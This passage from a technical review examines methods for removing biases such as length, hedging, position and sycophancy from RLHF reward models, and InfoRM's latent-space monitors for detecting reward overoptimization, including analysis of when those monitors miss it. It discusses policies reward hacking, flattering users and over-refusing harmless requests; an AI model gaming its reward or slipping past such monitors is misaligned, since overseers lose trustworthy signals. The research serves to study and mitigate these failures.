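Both preserving and compressing the hidden state improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. This result is more favourable to InfoRM than the re-run with PPO, and it comes from researchers with a competing method. But InfoRM's advantage depended on the base model. With a newer Gemma model of similar size, InfoRM scored slightly below the standard reward model on two of the four tests, while GRM stayed ahead on all four.

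This variant of GRM was more accurate on new datasets but did not rely less on style. On RM-Bench's hard subset, it ranked 32.0% of pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the standard model's 33.6%. This is understandable because a network that has to continue a text needs information about whether it is in the middle of a list and how far along the answer is.

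## Projecting directions out of finished reward models

Projection edits a reward model that is already trained, so it doesn't need the training run that bottlenecks and adversarial losses require. Fein and colleagues tried it on five public reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Llama or Qwen language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, from the OpenAssistant project, is an older and much weaker model based on DeBERTa.

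### Finding a direction and subtracting it

The method starts from contrasting answers that differ in the unwanted feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. For length, the contrast is between correct solutions to school mathematics problems and padded rewrites of the same solutions. For hedging, one answer begins "The answer is" and the other adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The reward model reads every answer, and the researchers record the hidden state just before the score head. If $\mu_+$ is the average hidden state of the answers with the feature and $\mu_-$ the average of those without it, the difference-of-means direction is

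$$p = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}.$$

Finding $p$ requires no gradient training, and about 500 examples were enough for most of the datasets. Null-space projection then subtracts from each hidden state its component along $p$:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 for complete removal, the setting that Fein and colleagues use in every experiment but one.

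On the examples that supplied the direction, complete removal makes the two averages equal. Write $d$ for their difference $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. Since $p$ points along $d$, projection turns the difference into

$$d - \alpha\,(p \cdot d)\,p = (1-\alpha)\,d,$$

which is zero at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ half the difference remains, and at $\alpha = 1.5$ it points the other way. Equal averages still allow the two groups to differ in other respects, and on new data the difference may have a different direction to begin with.

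Removing several features takes an extra step, because removing a second direction can put back part of the first. For example, removing $(1, 0)$ from the vector $(2, 1)$ leaves $(0, 1)$, and removing $(0.6, 0.8)$ from that leaves $(-0.48, 0.36)$, which again has a component along $(1, 0)$. The Gram-Schmidt procedure avoids this by subtracting from each new direction its components along the earlier ones and rescaling the remainder to length 1. Projection then removes everything in the space that the directions span, whatever their order.

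### The same edit in the score head

With a linear score head, nobody needs to touch the hidden states. Leaving out the constant, the score after projection is

$$w \cdot \big(h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h.$$

The right-hand side is the score of the original hidden state under an edited head, $w' = w - \alpha(w \cdot p)p$. For example, let $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, $w = (1, 0)$, $h = (2, 1)$ and $\alpha = 1$. The original score is 2. The component of $h$ along $p$ is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so the projected hidden state is $(2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, and its score is 0.8. Editing the head instead gives $w' = (1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$, and the score of the original hidden state is then $1.28 - 0.48$, also 0.8.

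The edit therefore adds no computation when the model runs, since it replaces one list of weights with another. A better score after projection is also not evidence that the feature has left the hidden state, because the edited head produces the same score with the feature still there.

The size and sign of the correction depend on $w \cdot p$. If the head rewards movement along the length direction, the edit lowers the scores of long answers, and if the head penalizes it, the edit raises them. The same procedure can correct a preference for padding in one reward model and for brevity in another. If $w$ is already at a right angle to $p$, the edit does nothing.

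As a side effect, the projection in this example also changes the weight on the second coordinate from 0 to −0.48. If that coordinate encodes confidence, for example, removing the length direction has created a penalty on confidence. This happens whenever the direction for the unwanted feature also has a component along something else.

With a nonlinear head, equal average representations don't guarantee equal average scores. Suppose that after projection all the concise answers have the value 0 in some coordinate, while the padded ones have −1 or 1 equally often. The two groups have the same average, so a linear head gives them the same average score, but a head that squares the coordinate gives the concise answers 0 and the padded ones 1. The effect of projecting in an earlier layer is even harder to predict, because later layers can rebuild the feature from other directions or other tokens,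 and may depend on it to compute something legitimate.

### Padding, hedging and position

For length, the reward model again chooses between a wrong answer and a correct one that is either short or padded. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after projection.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
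| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The AllenAI model had penalized padded solutions so heavily that it often scored wrong answers higher, and projection recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost to padding. DeBERTa's fall from 83.7% to near chance also counts as a success, because the original score came from favoring long answers. When the answers were of similar length, DeBERTa did not reliably score the correct one higher. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the change is too small to be statistically significant.

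Some of this improvement follows from the algebra. With a linear head, projecting out the direction gives short and padded solutions the same average score on the examples used to compute the direction. The test solutions are of the same kind and were written by the same language model, so tests on unrelated prompts are more informative.

Hedging had a larger effect on the original models. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After projection, the drop was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for all five models.

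Fein and colleagues want more than to remove the penalty for hedging. Ideally, hedging would lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, with correct answers always ranked above wrong ones. On a multiple-choice version of the mathematics problems (GSM8K-MC), Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the direct version 0.7% of the time, and projection raised this to 60.2%. But on questions the model ranked correctly, the rate at which it scored the direct version of the right answer higher fell from 100% to 59.9%. Subtracting one direction makes the model roughly indifferent to hedging on average, which brings it closer to the ideal ranking for wrong answers but further from it for right ones.

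After the edit, the model's preference between direct and hedged answers depends on whether it ranks the answers correctly. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, the edited Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the right answer 74.3% of the time where its ranking was correct and 23.1% where it was wrong. Before the edit, the figures were 98.8% and 87.2%. A large, uniform penalty on hedging had apparently masked a smaller response to the content.

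The third target was the position of the correct answer in a list of options. All five reward models were more accurate when the correct answer was in some positions than in others. For DeBERTa on GSM8K-MC, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points after projection. The other models improved less. In the multiple-choice format, two of the Skywork models hardly changed (17.2 to 16.0 and 7.6 to 7.7). When the options appeared in running text, projection widened the gap between the first and last positions in a few cases, such as from 3.3 to 5.5 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

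### Choosing the strength

Only one experiment varies $\alpha$, and it concerns stated confidence. The researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should score the high-confidence version highest on questions it can answer. They measured calibration as the rank correlation between the preferred confidence level and the model's own correctness, then removed the directions for the three confidence levels.

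| Reward model | Original | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Complete removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, which had been the best calibrated. The confidence directions in those two models evidently carried information about whether the answer was right. At $\alpha = 1.5$, where the formula reverses the difference between the groups, almost nothing useful is left in any model.

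A developer would need questions with known answers to pick $\alpha$ for each reward model. The best settings in the table were picked using the results themselves, so their gains are somewhat optimistic. Skywork-Llama-8B shows no meaningful gain, since 0.350 and 0.353 are well within each other's margins of error.

### Effects on other data

To check whether projection reduced the models' general accuracy, Fein and colleagues ran the edited models on RewardBench2, a broad benchmark of preference judgements. Average accuracy was 70.1% before projection, 69.3% after removing length, position or all the features together, and 70.1% after removing hedging. They report that every edit is "non-inferior" to the original, which means that the data rule out an average loss of 5 points or more. That margin is wide, since by their account 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the benchmark's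 leaderboard. The measured losses are more reassuring, although the average includes DeBERTa, which could lose little because it started at 26.4%, about what guessing among four answers would give. The largest loss among the stronger models was 1.9 points, for AllenAI without its length direction.

Accuracy does not measure the scale of the scores. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between good and bad answers from 10.68 to 7.64, while accuracy rose slightly, from 85.4% to 86.0%. Shrinking all the score differences in that proportion would have the same effect on reinforcement learning as raising the KL penalty coefficient by 40%. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale before and after any such edit. Otherwise, a policy may look less biased only because training changed it less.

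The length edit behaved differently on RewardBench2 than on the mathematics problems. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa, as intended, but rose for the other four models. The rise was significant for the AllenAI model, from 0.369 to 0.441. The increases follow from the formula, because these models penalize padding in mathematics and the edit therefore adds reward along the length direction on every prompt, including those where longer answers already scored higher.

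Fein and colleagues interpret the increases as the expected result of repairing models that had overcorrected for length. They could be right, because better answers in the benchmark may well be longer, and we can't tell this apart from bias using a pooled correlation. But their interpretation requires the correct correlation to be higher than the one they first measured, and they have no independent estimate of the correct value. The direction they removed separates a worked solution from a padded one, and it may not correspond to length in a recipe or a cover letter.

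Best-of-$N$ selection is closer to actual use. A language model writes $N$ answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The researchers used 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, they fitted a new length direction by contrasting the two longest answers with the two shortest on 293 prompts, and tested it on 512 others. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. A judge that adjusts for length preferred the edited models' selections to the originals' for four of the five reward models. The edited DeBERTa won 54.4% of comparisons, and the three edited Skywork models won between 51.5% and 51.8%. The edited AllenAI model won only 46.2%, a significant loss, even though its correlation with length moved closer to zero, from −0.061 to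 −0.011.

On mathematics problems, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models' scores had almost no correlation with length among answers to the same problem, and each model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The padding penalty therefore made little difference when a language model supplied the candidates, though it looked serious in the constructed comparisons, perhaps because few of the language model's answers were padded to nearly three times the usual length.

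Projection did better in these tests than a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how the score varies with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, that method cut the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.116 in absolute value, slightly more than with no correction. Only this within-prompt correlation affects which answer is selected, because selection compares answers to the same prompt.

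Lamparth and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the projection method, prove that no score on a fixed dataset can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overshoots, even if the test has access to the true reward. In their proof, the same reward model and correction produce a different outcome for each of four starting policies, although every measurement on the fixed dataset is the same. They recommend testing with at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and flattery in the winning answers. The best-of-64 results are incomplete by that standard because they come from a single policy and show the effect on length but not on confidence.

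### Agreement with the user

Projection failed most clearly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues studied a simple form of it, testing whether a reward model favours an answer suggested in the user's message. On questions the models could otherwise answer, they favoured a wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers projected out the difference between replies that agreed with the suggestion and replies that disagreed.

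Projection made the AllenAI model worse in both respects on GSM8K-MC. The rate at which it followed correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while the rate at which it followed wrong suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got right rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. In other cases, both rates fell. On BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time instead of 36.5%, and correct ones 16.8% of the time instead of 57.0%. Averaged over the five models and four datasets, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 44% to 38%, and agreement with correct ones from 51% to 27%.

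The contrast used to find the direction helps explain this, because it isolates agreement with the user regardless of whether the user is right. A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, so a reward model that doesn't use it avoids pressure from mistaken users but also loses useful information when the suggestion is correct.

### Low-complexity and high-complexity biases

Fein and colleagues use these results to divide biases into two kinds. Length, hedging and position are low-complexity biases, which a single direction (or a few) captures well enough for projection to help. Agreement and sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models are high-complexity biases, which are entangled with useful signals. They discovered the style bias by comparing each reward model's scores with how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under nine others. The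 average correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

They describe the division as empirical, a record of which biases a linear correction works on. That makes it a useful guide to what a developer should try first, but it doesn't explain the outcomes, because "low-complexity" then means little more than that projection worked. They also fitted linear classifiers to the hidden states. The results add some independent support for the division, since in most of the models the classifiers could barely tell agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one.

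That finding suggests an explanation based more on the desired behaviour than on the geometry of the bias. Padding should never affect the ranking, so the right correction is the same for every answer. Agreement should raise an answer's score when the user is right and lower it when the user is wrong, and no fixed subtraction can do both, even if a single direction represents agreement well.

The researchers class hedging as low-complexity, although it has the same structure as agreement. They judged the hedging edit mainly by how far it reduced an excessive penalty, and the agreement edit by whether it kept the useful half of the behaviour. By the second standard, the hedging edit would also look mixed, because the preference for direct correct answers fell from 100% to 59.9%. The evidence is weaker for position and writing style. Position counts as low-complexity although projection made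 little difference to some of the models. For writing style, the researchers tested only whether a classifier could still detect the style after they removed a direction, not how the removal affected the scores, so there is no direct evidence that this bias resists the edit.

### Learning which direction to edit

Two later methods also change only the score head. *HARVE* (2026) removes the subspace spanned by several directions associated with reward hacking from the head's weights. In tests on eight reward models, it handled the targeted kinds of hacking better than fine-tuning did. Removing the whole subspace worked better than removing only its stylistic part or the part for any single category, which is consistent with the directions not being at right angles to each other.

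*BiasReducer* obtains its directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that encodes a hidden state using a few active features out of many learned ones, then reconstructs the state from them. Training ties one feature to each of several attributes, including length, formatting, hedging, confidence and sycophancy, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder learns features without labels. Each tied feature's activation $z$ measures how strongly its attribute is present.

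The edit itself then follows the formula above, with $p$ pointing along the covariance between the hidden state and $z$. If $z$ has only two values, that covariance is proportional to the difference of means, and the two methods remove the same direction. For a graded attribute, the covariance uses all the intermediate values as well. At full strength it makes the edited score uncorrelated with $z$ on the fitting data, because

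$$\mathrm{Cov}(w' \cdot h,\, z) = w' \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = 0.$$

On three benchmarks, editing along the direction the autoencoder uses to reconstruct a feature raised accuracy by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points, while editing along the covariance direction raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0. An attribute can vary with many parts of the hidden state besides the one the autoencoder assigns to it, and the head may use any of them.

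For a new dataset, *BiasReducer* ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking requires no preference labels. Combining several edits raised average accuracy over five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard subset and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human comparisons in which style favours the losing answer. Both sets consist of pairs in which superficial features favour the wrong answer, so a reward model that had merely reversed its bias would also become more accurate on them. Limiting how much accuracy can fall on ordinary validation pairs offers some protection against this.

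The method was also tested in policy training, which Fein and colleagues did not do. Two small language models were trained against the original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. With the edited version, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and an AI judge rated their quality at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B's answers averaged 291 words instead of 318, with quality unchanged at about 4.0. The judge also found less sycophancy with the edited version, 0.04 instead of 0.08 for Qwen and 0.03 instead of 0.11 for Llama. This seems to contradict the view that sycophancy resists linear edits, but the judge checked only for excessive agreement and would not have detected a loss of useful agreement. The Mistral model was also among those that gained most from the edits on the benchmarks, so other reward models may show smaller effects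 in training.

### Switching off features in early layers

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes much earlier in the network. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in two versions with the same words, one with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type, lists) and one in plain text. They used existing sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B to find features that were reliably more active on the formatted version, and selected ten from the first ten layers. Most of the strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and one of them responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type. Whenever the reward model processes an answer, the method sets the ten selected features to zero and passes the reconstructed hidden states to the next layer.

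Across six Llama reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard subset, where the wrong answer has the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy subset, where the right answer has the better formatting, and by 1.0 point where both answers have the same formatting. One would expect this pattern from models that rely less on formatting. But part of the effect may come from reconstruction error, which shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 on average even with no feature switched off.

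Sun and colleagues argue that debiasing requires sparse features, because a simpler edit brought overall accuracy down to between 47.6% and 59.5%. That edit subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states at each layer. Fein and colleagues report small losses, but they used projection, which removes each answer's own component along the direction. The simpler edit subtracts the same vector from every answer, including those with no formatting to remove.

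Subtracting a constant just before a linear head would lower all scores equally and change no ranking. In the early layers, it shifts plain answers as far as formatted ones, into a region that neither kind occupied before. It also overshoots, because a transformer's layers add to a running total, so a difference that arises in one layer carries into the next and is subtracted again. The bias seems to reverse in one Skywork model, whose accuracy falls from 88.9% to 20.8% on the easy subset and rises from 47.3% to 81.5% on the hard one. The comparison is evidence against subtracting a constant in early layers, but it doesn't show whether sparse features do better than projection.

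Features found in one reward model also affected others with the same Llama base, but with more side effects. Switching off the Skywork model's features in a reward model from the Tulu 3 project raised hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and overall accuracy by 6.5 points. The models share a representation of formatting but differ in how they use it.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons as the reward model runs, choosing those whose activity rises or falls with each of five biases. Most of the neurons that track length are in the part of the attention mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a token draws on, while neurons for the other biases are often in the feed-forward layers. *SAFER* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find safety-related features in reward models,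 then uses those features to choose which preference pairs to alter or discard. Any change to the reward model therefore comes through retraining.

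## Latent outliers as a sign of overoptimization

Developers who train a policy against a reward model cannot tell from the reward score when overoptimization begins. Miao and colleagues propose detecting it in InfoRM's latent space, where they claim overoptimized answers lie far from the SFT model's answers while the policy's other answers stay close. InfoRM only has to encode the answers, so it can also monitor a policy trained against a different reward model.

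The 2024 paper supports this claim with t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. The plots show the latent codes of answers to prompts from 16 datasets, before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the answers that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimized appear well outside the cluster of the SFT model's answers. Training with InfoRM produces far fewer of these outliers than training with a standard reward model, which produces many.

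### The Cluster Separation Index

To follow the outliers during training, Miao and colleagues defined the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). A clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups the policy's answers according to how densely their latent codes lie together. The codes in each cluster $C_i$ are then averaged to give its centroid, and $d_i$ is the straight-line distance from that centroid to the nearest SFT answer. The index weights each distance by the number of answers in the cluster:

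$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

For example, let three SFT answers lie at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Six of the policy's answers form a cluster with its centroid at $(1,1)$, 1 unit from the nearest SFT answer. Two more form a cluster with its centroid at $(4,4)$, 5 units from the nearest SFT answer. The CSI is $6 \times 1 + 2 \times 5 = 16$. Doubling the number of answers in each cluster, with the same policy and centroids, would raise the CSI to 32. Dividing by the number of answers would give 2 in both cases.

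The CSI isn't zero even for an unchanged policy, because the average of a cluster in a high-dimensional space can be far from every answer in it. If the codes had 128 independent dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, a typical answer would be about 11 units from the average. Only changes in the index are therefore informative.

The index can also miss scattered outliers. DBSCAN treats isolated points as noise, and common implementations give them all the same label. The published pseudocode loops over every label, so it would count these points as one more cluster. Two answers far out on opposite sides of the rest would then have a centroid in the middle and might add almost nothing to the index.

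On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the CSI of a policy trained with a standard reward model rose abruptly between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, and outliers appeared in the plots at the same time. With InfoRM, the CSI stayed much lower. Miao and colleagues found that the CSI also matched the plots on the other datasets. Since both use the same latent codes, this match shows that the CSI detects outliers, but it is not separate evidence that outliers are overoptimized.

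The 2024 paper also describes an early-stopping rule. At each evaluation, the rule divides the latest change in the CSI by the average of all earlier changes, ignoring their signs, and stops training if the ratio exceeds 10. If the index has been changing by about 5 per evaluation, a change of 60 ends the run. Sample size cancels out of the ratio, provided every evaluation uses the same number of answers.

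This rule responds to sudden jumps but can miss steady growth. An index that doubled at every evaluation would trigger it only at the eleventh evaluation, when the index would be 2,048 times its starting value. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor reacts with some delay and requires extra runs on test prompts.

### A test based on Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, although SFT answers may vary much more in some directions than in others. In the 2025 extension, Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance instead:

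$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the SFT answers' codes. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each coordinate's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation. The result doesn't depend on the scale of the latent space, which is useful because stronger compression can shrink all Euclidean distances even when the policy hasn't changed.

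If the SFT codes follow a Gaussian distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. This gives each answer a p-value, the probability that an SFT answer would have a $D^2$ at least as large. In two dimensions the p-value is $e^{-D^2/2}$, which falls below 0.01 when $D^2$ exceeds 9.21. The table shows three answers for SFT codes centred on $(0,0)$ with standard deviations of 1 and 2.

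| Latent code | Straight-line distance | $D^2$ | p-value | Outlier at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,2)$ | 2.8 | 5.00 | 0.082 | No |
| $(0,5)$ | 5.0 | 6.25 | 0.044 | No |
| $(4,0)$ | 4.0 | 16.00 | 0.0003 | Yes |

Because SFT answers vary twice as much in the second coordinate, the answer at $(4,0)$ is an outlier and the one at $(0,5)$ is not, even though $(0,5)$ is farther away in a straight line.

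The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers with a p-value below 0.01. If 70 of 1,000 answers have p-values below 0.01, the MOP is 7%. An unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%, however many answers the developers sample.

Miao and colleagues tracked the MOP for policies built on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. With a standard reward model, the MOP was low at first and rose sharply later in training, while with InfoRM it stayed low. They also used the MOP to decide when to stop training a Llama2-7B policy with the standard reward model. In GPT-4's comparisons on two sets of prompts, the resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty. This is good evidence that the MOP can be useful in practice, though a comparison with simpler stopping rules, such as a limit on KL divergence or answer length, would make it stronger.

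### The Gaussian assumption

The 1% figure depends on SFT codes being Gaussian. Miao and colleagues discard samples outside a high-probability ellipsoid to bring the codes closer to a Gaussian. This removes the most distant answers, so the estimated spread is too small. If the codes were exactly Gaussian in two dimensions and the filter kept the central 95%, the estimated variance would be 84% of its true value, and about 2.1% of ordinary SFT answers would exceed the threshold instead of 1%.

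A more serious error can occur when SFT answers form separate groups. Suppose 5% of them are refusals that form a tight cluster far from the rest. As the gap between the groups grows, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the refusals from the overall mean approaches $0.95/0.05 = 19$, more than twice the two-dimensional threshold. The test would flag refusals that the SFT model itself gives, and the MOP would rise if the policy refused more often, whether or not it was right to refuse. If the filter discarded the refusals from the reference sample, their distance would be even larger.

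The test also becomes less sensitive to a shift in one direction as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose reinforcement learning moves every code by three standard deviations along a direction that represents length. In two dimensions, the test would flag more than half of the answers. In 128 dimensions, a typical SFT answer already has a squared distance of 128 and the threshold is about 168, so the shift would raise the MOP only from 1% to about 4%.

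It is unclear how many dimensions the published test used. According to a footnote in the 2025 paper, the codes first pass through a "locality-preserving mapping", which makes overoptimized answers easier to identify as outliers. The footnote does not name the mapping or give its output dimension. Because this step was meant to make the outliers stand out, MOP curves are weaker evidence than the paper's plots of Mahalanobis distance in the original latent space.

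### Distance as a penalty

Information bottleneck latent regularization (IBL) uses the distance in training as well as for monitoring. The policy maximizes the expected value of

$$r(x) - \gamma D(s),$$

where $r(x)$ is the score of answer $x$, $s$ is its latent code, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A KL penalty discourages changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. IBL has no effect on a change in wording that leaves the latent code the same, so Miao and colleagues argue that it gives the policy more freedom to improve.

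They had GPT-4 judge policies trained with InfoRM and IBL against policies trained with InfoRM and a KL penalty. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that IBL won and lost. PKU-SafeRLHF is a collection of safety-related prompts.

| Policy | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 40.6 / 18.6 | 31.5 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 | 44.8 / 17.7 | 36.7 / 28.2 |
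| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 | 42.7 / 20.8 | 34.0 / 21.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 | 50.2 / 11.2 | 31.7 / 24.8 |

IBL's lead over InfoRM with a KL penalty was large on the helpfulness prompts and small on the harmlessness prompts. Its lead over InfoRM with no penalty showed roughly the reverse pattern, at 15 to 26 percentage points on the harmlessness prompts but only 3 to 12 on the helpfulness prompts. The KL penalty therefore seems to have prevented most of the damage on harmlessness prompts but considerably reduced helpfulness, while IBL gave similar protection without that reduction.

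The harmlessness results also show why InfoRM needed a penalty. For Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained with InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons with a policy trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty, and lost 37.8%. With the IBL penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. IBL helped less when Miao and colleagues trained with twice as many helpful as harmless prompts, which lowers the risk of overoptimization. In that setting, the policy trained with IBL won 28.5% of harmlessness comparisons with the plain InfoRM policy and lost 19.8%, and the two were almost level on helpfulness.

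### The link to pessimistic reinforcement learning

Miao and colleagues describe IBL as equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximizes the lowest reward that is consistent with the data. Their derivation assumes a linear reward, $r = \theta \cdot s$. Training gives an estimate $\hat\theta$, and the true weights lie somewhere in an ellipsoid around it:

$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta - \hat\theta) \le B.$$

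Here $B$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives the lowest score that any weights in the ellipsoid assign to the code $s$:

$$\min_\theta\; \theta \cdot s = \hat\theta \cdot s - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s}.$$

Measuring codes from the SFT mean turns the last square root into $D(s)$, and $\sqrt{B}$ becomes the penalty strength $\gamma$. This change of origin is reasonable because preferences depend only on differences between scores. The result helps explain why the penalty should be larger in directions where SFT answers vary little, because the data contain little information about the reward there.

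The equivalence does not hold exactly for InfoRM because its score head is a nonlinear network. The shape of the ellipsoid should also depend on differences between the two answers in each preference pair. Miao and colleagues replace the covariance of these differences with twice the SFT covariance, which is valid if both answers are independent draws from the SFT model and the codes average zero. But two answers to the same prompt are usually similar. If their codes have a correlation of 0.9 in some dimension, the variance of the difference is 0.2 times the variance of a single code, not 2 times. The penalty then greatly overstates how much information the preference data provide about the reward in that dimension. The preference answers in these experiments also did not come from the SFT models.

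The derivation also chooses the worst weights separately for each answer. Pessimism about a whole policy requires one set of weights for all its answers, and the penalty then depends only on the average code. If half the codes lie three standard deviations to one side of the SFT mean and half lie three to the other, this policy-level penalty is zero, while IBL applies a penalty of $3\gamma$ to every answer. The derivation claims that the two objectives are equal, but they are not, and IBL is the more cautious one. The argument is better read as a motivation for using Mahalanobis distance than as a proof that IBL prevents overoptimization.

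### How GPT-4 identified overoptimized answers

The evidence that outliers are overoptimized depends on labels from GPT-4. In their 2025 paper, Miao and colleagues collected these labels for all four language models on 15 datasets, including general instructions, factual questions and safety prompts. They report that the answers labelled overoptimized had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policy's other answers in every setting.

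GPT-4 saw a prompt and one answer, and its instructions were to mark the answer as "hacking" in any of three cases:

- It severely repeats the same content.
- It refuses a harmless request out of excessive caution.
- It departs extensively from the question.

GPT-4 labeled each answer without the reward score or an SFT answer to the same prompt, so its labels could identify conspicuously bad answers but not whether optimization had made an answer worse while raising its score. The criteria omit invented facts, flattery and unjustified confidence. They cover failures such as refusals and long repetitions, which differ so much from ordinary answers that many representations might separate them. Miao and colleagues say that the labels agree closely with human evaluation, citing *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which shares authors with InfoRM.

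Neither InfoRM paper reports precision, recall or a false-alarm rate. These figures matter most early in overoptimization, when few answers are affected. Suppose the test catches 90% of overoptimized answers and flags exactly 1% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 answers are overoptimized, it flags 188, of which 180 are overoptimized. If only 10 are overoptimized, it flags about 19, of which 9 are overoptimized. The MOP, the share of answers flagged, then rises only from 1% to 1.9%.

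The low MOP of policies trained with IBL is not independent evidence of success, because the penalty directly reduces the distance used to compute MOP. The results with InfoRM alone are more informative. The policy trained this way produced few outliers, even though its reward depended on its latent codes and so gave it an incentive to change them. GPT-4 also labelled fewer of its answers as overoptimized. For several competing reward models, however, Miao and colleagues assessed overoptimization only from outliers in InfoRM's latent space, which assumes that these outliers are a valid sign of overoptimization.

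A more direct test would use a gold reward model. The 2024 paper used one in its simulations but reported the CSI only for experiments on real preference data. Comparing the CSI or MOP with the gold score would show whether either gives warning before quality falls, and whether it does so better than KL divergence, which also grows during training. No independent replication of the outlier result has been found. Later comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues tested InfoRM's accuracy and the policies trained with it, but not its use as a detector of overoptimization.

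### Change and harm

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an answer is for the SFT model, and an unusual answer can be an improvement. Suppose one latent coordinate represents careful checking and another represents flattery, each with a standard deviation of 1. A policy that learns to check its work might produce an answer 3.5 standard deviations above the mean on the first coordinate. Its squared distance is 12.25, so the two-dimensional test flags it. An answer that is 2 standard deviations more flattering than usual has a squared distance of 4 and passes.

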